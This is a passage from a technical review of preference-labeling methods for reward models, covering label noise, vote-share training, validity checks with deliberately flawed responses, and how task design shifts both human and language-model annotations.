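Requiring unanimity made almost no difference, even though identifying the unanimous pairs takes three labels per pair. The team warns that this result may not hold for tasks that need factual precision, which fits the consistency column in Gooding and Mansoor's results.

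Agreement mattered more for testing the models than for training them. On test pairs with one random label, the trained models scored between 58.9% and 61.5%, compared with about 59% before training, so these scores hid most of the improvement. Noise in the test labels partly explains this. If each test label is right 84% of the time, a real gain of 4 points shows up as only 2.7 points. A test set with unanimous labels makes progress easier to see, but it doesn't measure how the model handles pairs people disagree on.

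Other results show that filtering can help if it removes the right data. *Users as Annotators* (2025) filtered users by how attentively they seemed to compare responses. Each setting tested had its own best cutoff, because a lenient one let in careless labels and a strict one left too little data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used reward models to decide whether to keep a pair's label or reverse it. People agreed with 86% of the labels that its combined filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. With a single older reward model as the filter, they agreed with only 69% to 72% of the kept labels and 57% to 61% of the reversed ones.

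Reversing a wrong label corrects the data and keeps the pair. Dropping every pair on which labelers disagree removes difficult comparisons as well as mistakes, which may be why it helps so little.

### How reward models cope with wrong labels

Reward models tolerate a fair amount of random error in their training labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomizing 25% of the labels lowered a model's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 80.4%. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed 10% of the labels in Anthropic's 2022 preference data, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

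Accuracy doesn't always reveal damage, though. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The more labels he had reversed, the less the selection helped. With half reversed, selection was no better than picking at random, even though the faulty model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses. So the nearly equal accuracies in *CharacterFlywheel* don't guarantee that the models would choose equally good responses. A designer comparing two protocols should train a model on each set of labels and have people judge the responses each model selects.

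The harm from wrong labels also depends on which pairs they fall on. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in two ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest difference in reward score (clear pairs) or those with the smallest (close pairs). Reversing the clear pairs did little damage to the models, but reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed what they had learned. This is surprising, since labels on close pairs would seem to carry the least information. Real mistakes don't reverse every close pair, so the experiment probably exaggerates the danger. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that real disagreement concentrates on complex or ambiguous prompts, so a test that places errors at random is optimistic.

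Developers can also keep disputed pairs and train on the share of votes each response received. Recent evidence for this is mixed, and two of the tests come from text classification:

- In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a model trained on vote shares found 70.6% of the arguments with an unstated premise, compared with 60.8% for a model trained on majority labels. The two models also had different training objectives, so the vote shares may not account for the whole gain.
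- In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hateful and offensive posts, vote shares made no significant difference on any group of disputed posts.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, report consistent gains on four preference datasets, but they combined vote shares with another kind of label. Like Zhang and colleagues' reward model, theirs predicts each response's average score and how much opinions of it vary. They prove that comparisons alone can't determine both numbers. If response A's average score is 1 point higher than response B's, and opinions of each response have a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that 76% of people will prefer A. Doubling the gap and both standard deviations gives the same prediction.

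Fang and colleagues settle the scale by adding rough labels that rate each response as poor, average or good. They took these labels from other reward models and AI judges, but people could supply them by answering one extra question about each response.

### Checking validity with altered responses

The most direct check is to give labelers pairs with a known answer. The designer copies a good response and adds one mistake to the copy, such as advice to clean a kettle with bleach. The original is then the right choice regardless of the labeler's taste. About 200 such pairs per group are enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 90%, if no one labeler contributes too many of them. The mistakes should resemble ones that language models make, because labelers under any protocol will catch an absurd error.

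If labelers under the new guidelines agree more and also catch more planted mistakes, the designer has good evidence of real improvement. If they agree more without catching more of the mistakes, they may have learned a shortcut.

A designer can find out which shortcut labelers are using by changing a response in ways that shouldn't affect their votes. For example, the designer can pad response A with polite sentences that add no information, then have some labelers compare the original with response B and others compare the padded version with B. If padding raises A's share of the votes from 50% to 65%, labelers are rewarding length. If the effect is larger under the new guidelines, that would suggest that the extra agreement comes partly from length. The same test works for headings, bullet points or a confident tone, as long as the designer has decided that these shouldn't count. That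 decision is needed because some changes in style, such as a friendlier tone, may be real improvements to some users.

### Repeats, explanations and outside labelers

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing labelers some items again in a later session, rewording others without changing their meaning, and shuffling the order. Removing labelers who answer inconsistently can change the majority verdict, so a designer should look at the items before acting on a failed check.

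Labelers who interpret a quality differently can still pass these checks. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can repeat their own choices perfectly. Asking several questions about each quality, or interviewing a few labelers about what they looked for, can expose the difference.

Written explanations are less reliable evidence than they seem, because people can give a sensible explanation for a choice they never made. Wu had 50 people choose between two AI responses and then justify their choice. On four trials each, Wu secretly showed them the response they had rejected and presented it as the one they had picked. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials. One praised the accuracy of an answer that wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. This doesn't prove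 that the original choices were arbitrary, since people may forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

Labelers from outside the project provide a more independent check, as long as their votes don't help set the standard. Three people who label by flipping coins will each match the majority of their three votes 75% of the time. *NepPlural* (Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina, 2026) measured this effect in a dataset of Nepali comments about migration. A native speaker scored 0.80 on average against labels that all three speakers had helped set, but 0.75 against labels on which the other two agreed.

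For the kettle pair, the designer could recruit people who haven't seen the new guidelines, give them time to look things up, and ask which answer they would follow. If they also reject the answer that suggests bleach, the new sentence probably helped labelers notice a real danger. If trained labelers agree more with each other but less with outsiders, they may have learned a house style. When guidelines are supposed to override personal preferences, the outsiders should answer a narrower question, such as whether the advice is safe.

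The designer can also test this with a second task format, in which other labelers judge separately whether a user could safely follow each response. If labelers choose A in comparisons but others mark B as safe, the choices may reflect A's brevity instead of its safety. Individual labels often differ between formats because of noise, so the designer should look for a pattern across many pairs.

### Stable labels that depend on the design

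Recent experiments with AI labelers show that agreement and validity can diverge widely. Nyachhyon and colleagues had three language models label the attitudes and motives in 300 comments. The models' Fleiss' kappa was 0.17 when they received comments in batches through chat interfaces and 0.72 when they received one comment at a time. Native speakers reached 0.55.

Both protocols required the models to assign an attitude to every comment, although the native speakers judged that 39% of comments expressed none. The models mostly agreed on attitudes for those comments anyway, and the second protocol looked excellent by an ordinary agreement check. Their score against the human labels, where 1 is perfect, stayed near 0.50. Once the models could decline to assign an attitude, kappa fell slightly to 0.65, but their scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.86 on comments where two native speakers agreed.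 A preference protocol has the same flaw if labelers must choose between two dangerous answers about a kettle and can't reject both.

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of stability on a larger scale. Seven language models labeled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs, three times per design. The designs varied whether the models answered the two questions together or separately, whether they saw tweets one at a time or six at a time, and whether they reported their confidence. All the designs used the same definitions.

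| What the researchers compared | Median kappa |
|---|---|
| Three runs of the same model and design | 0.91 |
| The same model under two designs | 0.76 |
| A model and the human majority | 0.54 |

The gap between the first two rows probably understates the effect of the design. For the second row, Reiter and colleagues used each model's most common label from three runs, which removes some random variation.

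If two designs produce opposite labels for the same tweet, at least one label must be wrong under the shared definition. Repeating either design wouldn't show which, because each mostly reproduces its own labels. Reiter and colleagues didn't test which design was closest to the truth, so their results don't establish that any of them is valid, but they do show that a kappa of 0.91 isn't enough to establish validity.

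The instability also affected the overall results. The share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design. For offensive language, the usual margin of error for 3,000 tweets was ±1.5 points, but it grew to ±12.8 points once the researchers included variation between runs, designs and models. Labeling more tweets under one design would shrink only the ±1.5-point margin. In preference labeling, one model might likewise beat another under one reasonable protocol and lose under a different one.

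The task's design also affected how people labeled. Reiter and colleagues reanalyzed 44,900 human ratings of the same tweets, collected with five versions of the task. The share labeled offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 points across versions, compared with 4.6 for the language models. This comparison is rough because the people and the models weren't given the same versions.

A designer has to test a protocol on human labelers to learn how it affects them, even though trying it on language models first might save money. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people labeled offensive by 6 points, but raised the share that models labeled offensive by 2.7 points.
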